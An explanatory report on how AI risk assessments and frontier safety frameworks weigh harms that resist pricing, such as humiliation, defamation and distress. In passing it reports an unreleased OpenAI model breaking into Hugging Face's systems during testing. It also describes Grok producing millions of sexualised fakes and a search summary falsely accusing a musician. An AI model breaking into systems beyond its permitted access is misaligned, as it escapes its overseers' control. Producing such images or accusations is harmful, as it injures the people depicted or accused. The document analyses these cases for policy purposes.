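# How AI risk assessments weigh harms that resist monetary quantification

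## Which harms are hard to price, and what would underweighting them mean?

An AI risk assessment is a judgement of how much harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and what anyone should do about it. Developers make such assessments before releasing a model, governments before adopting a rule, and researchers when comparing dangers. They often express the severity of a harm in deaths or dollars. These units are useful because people mostly agree on what a death is and anyone can add up dollars. Humiliation, a ruined reputation and mental distress are hard to express in either unit, and people disagree about whether assessments give them too little weight as a result.

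The dispute particularly affects three kinds of tool. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding and limiting the most severe risks of its most capable models. A harm classifier is a model that labels text or images by category of harmful content, usually with a score. A cost-benefit analysis compares a decision's expected gains and losses, in money where possible.

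### Dignity, reputation and distress

Dignitary harm is a wrong to a person's standing as someone owed respect, whether or not the person loses money by it. Sexualised fakes are a clear AI example. From late December 2025, users of the social network X flooded Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with requests to undress women and children in real photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days were sexualised, including some 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. A more conservative review, in The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women among the 4.4 million images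 that Grok posted in nine days.

Reputational harm is damage to how other people see someone. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac says that Google's AI-generated search summary falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, reported that he learned of it in December 2025, when a First Nation near Halifax confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert. The First Nation later apologised. MacIsaac is suing Google for $500,000 each in general, aggravated and punitive damages, according to *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy* (Stoddard, 2026).

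Psychological harm ranges from brief upset to unhealthy dependence to diagnosable illness. Citron and Solove (2022), two American scholars of privacy law, divide it into emotional distress (painful feelings such as fear or embarrassment) and disturbance (the interruption of someone's peace and quiet). AI can cause this harm gradually. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a social media platform on which each post affects a user's mental health only slightly, but many posts together may do serious damage.

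One sexualised fake can do all three kinds of harm. It degrades the woman in it, may lead an employer to think she posed for it, and may leave her afraid to go to work. But one kind of harm can occur without another. If every viewer knows that the image is fake, her reputation may survive while the insult to her dignity remains. A man whose neighbours believe a false accusation against him has lost some of his reputation even if he never hears of it and so feels no distress.

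American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has long grouped many of these injuries together. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, lists the "dignitary torts" as offensive battery, defamation, false imprisonment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and four privacy torts, and treats the name as a catch-all. Abraham and White's *The Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts* likewise finds that courts and scholars have used dignity as little more than a label. Sugarman and Boucher's *Re-Imagining the Dignitary Torts* (2019) argues instead that all these torts are, at their core, about an affront to the victim's dignity and the distress it causes. If this is right, an assessor who scores dignity, reputation and distress separately and then adds the scores may overweight the harm by counting one injury three times.

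Some part of each of these harms can be counted or priced. A suicide belongs in any count of deaths if someone can trace it to the AI system. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from a Georgetown University research centre, requires a clear chain of events and a harm that would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. This is hard to establish for a suicide, which usually has several causes. Hoffmann and Frase also point out that psychological harm can lead to medical treatment, which has a price. People can lose business or employment through reputational harm, as Citron and Solove note, and MacIsaac's cancelled concert had a fee that someone could look up.

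These figures measure what a harm led to, which may be a small part of it. Citron and Solove show how this substitution can fail in privacy law. American courts often require plaintiffs in privacy cases to show a concrete injury, so people whose phones had leaked their personal data argued that the leak had drained their batteries and used up storage. A court accepted this as harm, though the battery wasn't why they had sued. Someone who suffers a severe injury without such side effects may have no case.

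### Uncounted, unpriced, incomparable

When people say that a harm "cannot be quantified", they may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

A harm may be hard to price because nobody has counted it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate the severity of reported AI incidents, took its original ten harm categories from an earlier taxonomy and later added psychological harm, which was not among them. Its scale still rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events. Better data can fix gaps of this sort. Until then, Gasiola and colleagues observe, anyone who estimates probability purely from past frequency will put the probability of an unrecorded harm at zero. A company that wants a low risk rating therefore has a reason not to collect records, a tactic Gasiola and colleagues include under "risk hacking".

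A harm can be quantified (expressed as a number) without being monetised (expressed in money). The Grok estimates, for example, put the number of images at 3 million but give no dollar value. Converting that count into dollars would require a value per image and a decision about whether images of a child, a politician and a private citizen should all carry the same value, and more counting would not provide either.

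The strongest claim is that the harm and money are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure both. Gasiola and colleagues find money a workable unit for the right to property but not for freedom of expression. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, the European Commission similarly said that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in monetary value. If this claim is correct, no survey or statistical technique can produce a monetary figure for such harms.

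Incommensurable things have no common unit, but they may still be ranked. A court that lets data protection prevail over a firm's freedom to do business has ranked the two for that case, and Gasiola and colleagues think an observer could piece together a rough ordering from many such rulings. A court award of money doesn't disprove incommensurability either. When an EU court ordered the Commission to pay one man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data abroad, it decided what the Commission owed, without finding that he would have sold the right for that amount.

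### How an assessment puts harms together

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, then add up over every possible event:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Expected loss is the sum of P(E) × s(E) over all possible events, where P(E) is the probability of an event E and s(E) is its severity. With a 30% chance of losing 1,000 and a 70% chance of losing nothing, the expected loss is 300. Severities can only be added if they are all in the same unit, so a harm with no value in that unit is left out of the total.

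The risk rating also depends heavily on what the assessor counts as an event. Suppose one chatbot conversation in a million leaves someone seriously distressed. The risk per conversation looks negligible. But if the service handles ten million conversations a day, it distresses about ten people daily, and at least one such case in a year is almost certain. Both descriptions are accurate, but a company that wants a low rating will prefer to report the risk per conversation.

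Assessors can also use what Gasiola and colleagues call a severity-first approach, in which they set a minimum severity and estimate probabilities only for harms that pass it. This protects against a known fault of multiplying severity by probability, which can make a rare catastrophe look mild, but it underweights small, frequent harms. If the minimum is 50 points, a one-in-ten chance of an event worth 100 points is fully assessed, even though its expected severity is only 10. Ten thousand humiliations worth one point each total 10,000, but all of them are excluded if the assessor considers them one at a time.

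An ordered scale sorts harms into levels instead of converting them to a common unit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and described each one separately for physical, financial and less tangible harms. Comparing different types of harm this way is valid only if the harms described at a given level are equally bad.

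### Three ways to lose weight

A policy's scope can exclude a harm before anyone weighs it. A policy that covers only harms above a severity threshold of, say, 50 deaths or one billion dollars excludes the defamation of one musician, or even a million musicians, unless their financial losses total one billion dollars.

A harm can also appear in the text of an assessment but add nothing to the total. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a reporting form designed for the OECD. Anyone filing a report must state the type of harm, and the options include psychological, reputational and human-rights harm. A separate, optional field for quantifying the harm lists economic losses, deaths, injuries, the number of people affected, compensation and "other". The number of people affected doesn't show how severe the harm was, since a person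 who was humiliated and a person whose postcode the system got wrong can each be entered as one. The OECD's existing incident monitor has a severity field, but according to the paper it relates mostly to physical harm. The monitor's entry on the MacIsaac case, *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (OECD, 2026), records both reputational harm and economic loss. An analyst adding up such entries later could include the lost concert but would have little way to include the damage to reputation.

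Finally, a harm can be given a number that has no effect on the decision. A classifier may score a picture as degrading when the company has attached no action to the score. Or analysts may value the distress a rule would prevent at $5 million when the rule costs $2 billion. A harm can be weighed properly and still not change a decision, but the second case is a concern if no plausible amount of distress could have changed it, or if $5 million was too low. Comparing the two figures cannot establish whether the estimate was too low.

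### Too little compared with what?

Underweighting means giving a harm less influence on a decision than a stated benchmark says it should have. At least four benchmarks are available.

The preferences of affected people are the most direct evidence. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) studied privacy incidents that participants had lived through and found harms missing from Citron and Solove's typology, such as the loss of psychological safety. So victims can report harms that specialists omitted. Survey answers also vary a great deal, and they depend partly on whether respondents have been targets or are imagining it.

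Court awards have the advantage of resting on evidence, and someone had to pay them. But they also reflect what the law allows claimants to recover. Citron and Solove report that American judges readily accept distress alone as harm in the traditional privacy torts but doubt it in most other contexts. One federal appeals court has held that unwanted text messages cause harm, while another has held that a single text does not. A claimant who proves a wrong but no loss may receive nominal damages, typically one dollar, which would be an odd measure of the injury's value.

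Legal rights work differently, because the main issue is whether someone violated them. Gasiola and colleagues cite the AI Act, which bans police from using live biometric identification in public spaces, with some exceptions. The ban is based on the severity of the intrusion and does not weigh probability. By this standard, a harm can deserve to decide the outcome even if its expected value is small.

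Expert ratings allow comparison across many risks at once. Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025, and each expert could see the others' reasoning and revise their ratings. Their top five were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information. However, the ratings are a flawed test for underweighting. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss, in which case the ratings could not be used to detect the same bias elsewhere. They also acknowledge that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent.

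Ethical theory may offer a limited way to compare harms without pricing them. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, scored how directly each of 11 ethical theories condemns various harms, with 3 points for direct condemnation. Physical harm averaged 2.91, psychological harm 2.45, reputational harm 2.09 and financial harm 1.91. Reputational harm scored above financial harm, but the two researchers assigned the scores themselves, and a theory can directly condemn a trivial harm, so the scores don't measure severity.

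The benchmarks give different results because they measure different things. A woman shown in a single sexualised fake image may rank it among the worst things that have happened to her. A court may award her a large sum or nothing, depending on where she sues and what she can prove. In terms of rights, the first image is already a complete violation. That one image would presumably sit at the bottom of a scale whose top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion. An assessment that rates it as minor therefore underweights it by some of these standards but not others, so a critic has to say which standard they are using and why it suits the decision.

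To show that the bias is systematic, a critic would also need to find the same harms underweighted, against the same benchmark, in instruments with different authors and purposes, and to show that no other instrument compensates. A policy on bioweapons that omits defamation has a narrow purpose, and defamation law may already deal with that harm well. A single case of underweighting could also be an ordinary mistake, and such mistakes sometimes give a harm too much weight instead.

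The instruments would also have to be reasonably independent, and some are not. MIT's tracker took its original categories from the Georgetown centre's work. Saeri and colleagues drew on the same work for their severity scale, and Perset and colleagues consulted an incident database that uses it. A gap in all three might be one omission that later authors copied.

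## What do frontier safety frameworks count as severe harm?

Large AI developers build their frontier safety frameworks around what a model can do. A developer starts from a disaster, such as an epidemic caused by an engineered virus, and works out how a model could contribute to it. The developer then describes the ability a model would need, tests new models for it, and commits to safeguards if a model has it. Severity matters mainly at the start, because the framework includes no tests or safeguards for a harm that the developer does not class as severe, however common that harm is.

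### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most explicit definition, counting a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it could lead to harm on that scale. The three it tracks are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

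When a model reaches the level OpenAI calls High in a tracked category, the company may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and its guideline is to halt development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

This version dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that most of the text goes back to December 2023 and that OpenAI thinks it no longer fits the systems it is building. No successor appears to be public as of early December 2026. OpenAI still used the existing thresholds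 in its 1 September post *Path to Astra*, which classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Severity is one of five criteria, and OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets all of them:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI in that area to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
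3. Severe: at least one plausible scenario in the area reaches the definition above.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

### Three harms against the five criteria

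OpenAI has published its decision on persuasion but not on humiliation, defamation or dependence, so readers have to apply the five criteria to these themselves. The words "severe harm" appear in the first, second and fifth criteria as well as in the severity criterion, so a harm that is not severe enough formally fails four of the five. To find out whether it would be excluded for any other reason, readers have to apply the other criteria to the harm regardless of its size.

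The sexualised fakes that users made with Grok fit most of the criteria well. The path from model to harm is short and well documented. A tester can measure the capability by asking for such pictures and counting how often the model complies. A victim feels the humiliation as soon as she learns of the image, and nobody can delete every copy. Whether the harm is new is debatable, because people could already make fake nudes in 2021. But they could not make 3 million of them in 11 days at almost no cost, and OpenAI's wording allows scale and cost to count.

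The fakes fall short on severity. Even if "hundreds of billions" means only $200 billion, each of the 3 million images would have to cause about $67,000 of economic damage, and humiliation is not economic damage. OpenAI's definition also counts grave injuries, and two thousand of them would be one for every 1,500 images. That is less obviously out of reach, but only if a psychiatric injury can be "grave", which the definition leaves open.

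A false accusation by an AI system, like the one Ashley MacIsaac attributes to Google's search summary, has more trouble meeting the criteria. MacIsaac is claiming $1.5 million in total. Well over 100,000 people would have to win as much before the sum reached $200 billion, and a large part of each award would punish the company or compensate for distress rather than cover economic loss. The harm is also awkward to measure, because OpenAI asks for tests of capabilities and inventing a crime is an error. A more capable model may make that error less often, in which case a capability test would rate the safer model as riskier. The outcome is not new either, since careless newspapers and malicious neighbours ruined reputations long before 2021. The case is mixed on the last criterion, because MacIsaac lost a concert straight away, but the First Nation that cancelled it later apologised, so some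 repair was possible.

Unhealthy dependence on a chatbot gives almost the opposite result to the fakes. Severity is the easier part, because OpenAI's definition does not require the injuries to happen in one event. On a service with 500 million users, 2,000 deaths or grave injuries would mean one user in 250,000, though proving that the chatbot caused them would be hard. But dependence builds up over months and varies with the user, so tests before release may measure it poorly. It is also slow, and it can be remedied through treatment or changes to the product. A suicide is irremediable, but a company that watched for warning signs would often have time to act before one.

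| Criterion | Sexualised fakes | Invented crime | Chatbot dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Probably, though causation is hard to prove |
| Measurable | Yes | Doubtful: an error rather than a capability | Doubtful: develops after release |
| Severe | No, unless psychiatric injury can be grave | No | Possibly, with enough users |
| Net new | Arguable, on scale and cost | Probably not | Arguable |
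| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Partly | Mostly not |

Lowering the severity threshold would probably bring the fakes into the framework, but dependence would still be excluded because it develops gradually. The difficulty of pricing harm explains the exclusion of the fakes much better than the exclusion of dependence. To cover psychological harm, OpenAI would have to change the framework's fifth criterion as well as its third.

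### How persuasion left and manipulation came back

OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked persuasion, the category that came closest to covering a model's effects on people's minds. OpenAI dropped it in 2025, explaining that the framework is for risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria. It also believes that many of these risks need societal solutions, and it has supported technical standards and state legislation for showing where digital content came from.

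The company says it handles persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Its policies ban using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its staff investigate influence operations. It also continues to study models' effects on emotional well-being. Most of these measures concern politics, so they would do little to protect someone whom a chatbot persuades to stop seeing their friends.

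In the same revision, OpenAI created Research Categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the five criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, although it concedes that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Nuclear risk therefore came off the main list because it is hard to measure, but it stayed in the framework. OpenAI removed persuasion altogether, most likely because it does not think persuasion reaches the severity bar, whereas a nuclear attack clearly does.

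Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts commended the revised framework for its clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. They disagreed about the revision as a whole, so their reactions are weak evidence on persuasion in particular.

Manipulation returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework covers four "systemic" risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion. A chatbot that isolates one lonely user might fit this description but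 is unlike the examples.

OpenAI estimates both severity and probability for three of the four risks (weapons, cyber offence and loss of control). Its approach to manipulation, which it calls exploratory, is still in the early stages of development. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, but loss of control at least has three tiers, with descriptions and examples, while manipulation has none. OpenAI reviews the tiers when it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, so manipulation has no obvious way to affect that part of the decision.

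OpenAI's reason is that monitoring after release, rather than testing before it, may be the best way to deal with these risks. This is reasonable for influence operations, because a propaganda text looks much like a legitimate campaign leaflet, and the operation only becomes visible when someone posts thousands of copies from fake accounts. The argument is weaker for manipulation within a conversation, because a tester can stage such a conversation before release.

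### Severe without a number: Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's and Google's frameworks don't put a number on severe harm, so they provide a rough test of whether dollar thresholds are what keep dignity, reputation and distress out of these frameworks. If thresholds were the reason, these two should be more likely to include such harms.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The definition was the same in version 3.1 in April. The policy doesn't put a figure on these harms, but it does use Covid-19, which killed millions of people, as a comparison. In version 3.1, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons referred to damage far beyond that of Covid-19, while in version 3.4 it refers to events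 comparable to Covid-19 or worse. Anthropic (2026) says it revised this threshold in version 3.3 to track the threat more accurately.

Anthropic's policy has capability thresholds for making known chemical or biological weapons, making novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automating research. None concerns a model's effects on the people it talks to or depicts. "Destabilization of global systems" could include harm that nobody can price, such as a collapse of trust in elections, but the harm would still have to be global, so humiliating a million people individually would not qualify.

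Anthropic says its policy is meant to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs, and it publishes Risk Reports to explain whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. This comparison can easily become lopsided if the benefits include a few minutes saved for each of millions of users but the risks include only catastrophes, because small gains are then added up while small losses are left out. A fair comparison would have to add up both or leave out both.

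Google goes further than Anthropic on manipulation. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a critical capability level for it, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with it, and if this could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm "at severe scale". This definition is closer to psychological harm than OpenAI's because it covers what happens within a conversation. But the harm has to be large-scale, and Google, like OpenAI, calls its approach exploratory.

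Google recommends the same level of security for such a model as for one that could help with cyberattacks or weapons, which is protection against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It argues that more expensive security isn't warranted because manipulation does its damage more slowly and society can defend itself. Slowness can exclude a harm under OpenAI's fifth criterion, but Google treats it only as a reason to limit precautions.

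Google's unequal treatment of harms is clearest just below the severe level. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set one for weapons and another for models stealthy enough to undermine human control, but none for manipulation. If a model could help with a chemical attack too small to count as severe, Google would still have to assess the remaining risk and decide whether it was acceptable. It would have no such duty for a model whose manipulation did significant but not severe harm. Google says it may add tracked levels for other risks as its understanding of the threats develops, so manipulation may lack one because the research is immature rather than because it is a low priority, but the effect on decisions made today is the same either way.

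In this test, removing the dollar figure does little to bring personal harms into a framework. Anthropic's and Google's frameworks leave these harms out because the companies focus on large-scale disasters and because their lists of dangerous capabilities hardly cover such harms.

### The thresholds in law

Lawmakers have set lower thresholds. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would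 be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, similarly defined "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that bring it close to California's law.

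Three features of the Californian definition exclude dignitary and reputational harm, and the monetary threshold is the least important. Its term "property" is narrower than OpenAI's "economic damage". A woman who loses her job after a sexualised fake of her circulates has lost money, and a lawyer might argue that her wages were property, but the definition would still exclude her humiliation and the damage to her standing with colleagues.

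The words "single incident" exclude even deaths, the easiest harm to count, when they are spread out. Suppose a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 households over a year. That is more than 50 deaths, but each would normally be a separate incident, so the definition would not cover the risk. Someone could reply that the release of the chatbot was the incident and the suicides were its results. As with the risk per conversation in the earlier example, the answer depends on what one counts as the event.

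The law's list of conduct is probably decisive. It omits defamation and sexualised fakes but includes extortion, so it would cover a model that blackmailed people with fake nudes on its own initiative. Even then, the victims' fear and shame would not count towards the threshold unless they amounted to serious injury.

The European definition is wider. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, uses the same categories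 and lists public mental health, privacy and non-consensual intimate images among its examples of possible risks. Sexualised fakes could therefore count as a systemic risk in Europe, but they fall outside California's definition.

In practice the difference may be small. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers must identify any others themselves. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both legal systems, and the document describes a process for identifying risks, but so far that process has produced only the same four. The wide definition has restored manipulation to the list but has not added harm to dignity or reputation.

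OpenAI defines systemic risks as *including* those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident, so the figures illustrate the definition without setting a strict minimum. OpenAI could add a risk to fundamental rights in a future version of the definition without changing the figures.

All these texts share sources, so their agreement proves less than it would if they were independent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI then wrote a new framework to meet the resulting legal duties. The companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI drew its five criteria partly from Meta's framework, and Google cites both Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents.

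### Dollars per death

A threshold that pairs a number of people with a sum of money implies an exchange rate between them. Dividing the money by the people gives the sum at which its drafters treat financial loss as equally serious:

implied dollars per person = money threshold ÷ people threshold

| Threshold | People | Money | Implied dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | About $100 million |
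| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damages or losses | $20 million |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | $20 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage to money or property rights | $10 million |

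The figure for the *Preparedness Framework* is imprecise because "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" are ranges. The smallest amounts the plurals allow, 2,000 people and $200 billion, give $100 million per person. Using 9,000 people instead would lower the figure to about $22 million, while using $900 billion and 2,000 people would raise it to $450 million.

The drafters probably chose round numbers that sounded like a catastrophe, and either number alone is enough to meet the definition, so these ratios shouldn't be read as a considered price of a life. The ratios also differ by a factor of ten within the table, and a severity scale whose top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion implies only $100,000 per death.

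The thresholds still show how harms are weighted relative to each other. Three of the four count deaths and serious injuries together, so a serious injury has the same implied value as a death. Psychological harm would carry far more weight under these rules than critics suppose if a regulator accepted severe depression or post-traumatic stress as a serious injury, but none if the regulator read "injury" as physical. For psychological harm, the definition of "injury" matters more than the choice between $1 billion and $200 billion.

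The implied rate for harm to dignity and reputation is zero. The definition applies if D > 50 or L > $1 billion, where D is the number of people killed or seriously injured and L is the loss of property. Neither condition includes the number of people humiliated, so humiliation alone would not trigger the definition even if it affected a hundred million people. Thresholds are crude for every kind of harm, and the definition doesn't even add casualties to property losses. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in property losses meets neither condition, although it amounts to $1.7 billion at the law's implied rate of $20 million per person.

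OpenAI's legal framework sets lower thresholds for severe harm than the company's own framework. The threshold for deaths falls from at least 2,000 to about 50, and the monetary threshold falls from at least $200 billion to $1 billion. Lowering the thresholds does not, on its own, bring dignitary or reputational harms into scope.

### The case for a high bar

The companies give serious reasons for concentrating on the most severe harms. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures address many harms below the bar. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, the post that accompanied the 2025 revision, the company promised a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Anthropic says that it also considers risks other than catastrophic ones important, and that its usage policy and research on societal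 impacts deal with some of them, but that it wants to keep its safety framework focused on its most central measures. Google similarly presents its framework as a complement to its wider responsibility practices.

Events in 2026 support the argument about attention. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI paused training for about two weeks, and it now requires monitoring that uses roughly 20% extra computing power on its most capable training runs. The company misjudged the danger even though cybersecurity was one of only three areas it was tracking most closely. A list of thirty areas might have made such a mistake more likely.

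Restricting a model also suits some harms better than others. These frameworks restrict a model because of an ability that few systems have, such as guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen. But any model that can write fluent English can write a libel, so a threshold for that ability would have stopped the release of every chatbot of the past few years. That would have been an enormous loss for little gain, since people can libel one another without help. It makes more sense to let the company release the model and to restrict particular uses. If a company finds that its chatbot has been defaming people, it can correct the fault and compensate them, which is not possible after a pandemic.

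This is a persuasive reason to set a high bar and treat defamation separately, but less so to measure harm only in deaths, injuries and money. A company could keep a demanding threshold and also include, say, the production of sexualised images of a million real people without their consent. Such an event would be rare and countable, and would do its damage quickly. Including it would not affect a developer whose model refuses such requests. The usual objection is that a count of images does not show how badly each person suffered, but neither does a count of serious injuries, which OpenAI and the Californian legislature both accept.

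The claim that other policies handle the rest is harder to assess from the frameworks alone. The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to test its frontier models before release, to publish its reasons for releasing them, and to hold back a model with High capabilities until the safeguards are good enough. Employees can report breaches, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A usage policy that forbids customers from making fake nude images of strangers protects people much less if the company does not test whether its model will produce them, or would release the model regardless of the results.

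## How do AI companies handle harms outside those frameworks?

The companies' claim that other policies deal with humiliation, defamation and distress is convincing only if those policies lead them to test for such harms and act on bad results. Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating for cyber capabilities can delay a release. Emotional dependence would be treated as seriously only if a bad test result could have a comparable effect.

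### Anthropic's five dimensions

Anthropic sorts the possible harms of its Claude models into five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. Its Safeguards team uses this scheme, the Unified Harm Framework, to write the rules for using the models (the Usage Policy) and decide how to enforce them. The psychological dimension covers effects on mental health and cognitive functioning, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models*. Within each dimension, Anthropic considers seven factors: the harm's likelihood, scale and duration, the people it affects, its causes, how much the technology contributes, and how feasible it is to mitigate.

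This covers much more than deaths and financial losses. Slow harms such as dependence count because duration is a factor, whereas OpenAI's frontier criteria cover only harms that are instantaneous or irremediable. But dignity and reputation don't have their own dimensions. A reviewer could record a sexualised fake as a psychological harm or a violation of autonomy, and a false accusation as an economic harm if the victim lost work. The harm to a man whose neighbours wrongly think he is a criminal would be hard to classify if he never found out or lost any money.

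Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the framework as a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system. This lets reviewers consider distress without first putting a figure on it, but outsiders cannot tell how much it counts. Two reviewers could apply the framework to the same case and reach opposite conclusions while both following it.

Anthropic tests for some of these harms before releasing a model. Its safety evaluations check whether Claude follows the Usage Policy on topics such as child exploitation and self-harm, including in long conversations. Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grading. Separate evaluations test for political bias and for answers that change with a person's race, gender or religion.

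A bad test result may lead Anthropic to add guardrails. When its staff tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, they found it could help people produce and distribute spam. Before launching the tool, they built new detection methods and a way to disable it for abusive accounts. Anthropic does not specify a test score that would delay a release, on self-harm or any other topic.

Anthropic makes more formal decisions about catastrophic risks. Every three to six months, it publishes Risk Reports that explain whether it will continue developing and deploying its models in light of their risks. The reports go to its board and to outside reviewers, according to the transparency page that Anthropic (2026) updated in July. The company also studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but the page mentions no comparable decision for them.

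Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks this imbalance goes back to Anthropic's first safety policy. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that the company has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that current AI could do, such as through ordinary chatbot errors. Her criticism fairly describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is designed to address catastrophes, but is less fair to the company as a whole, because the Safeguards team works mostly on current harms.

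### OpenAI's tests for distress and reliance

OpenAI published more specific figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, obligations or well-being. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses in each area, trained its default model to follow them, and measured the result in three ways.

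Automated graders scored the model's answers in more than 1,000 difficult conversations per area. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses in all, comparing the model's answers with those of an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated how often the model gave poor answers to real users before and after the update.

| Area | Weekly users showing signs | Automated score, August to October 2025 | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Fewer poor answers to real users |
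|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 27% to 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% to 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% to 97% | 42% | About 80% |

The percentages are small, but OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the October percentages still held, about 1.35 million people a week would show signs of heightened attachment, and about 630,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT would not necessarily have harmed any of them, since many people would be ill or lonely even if they didn't use it.

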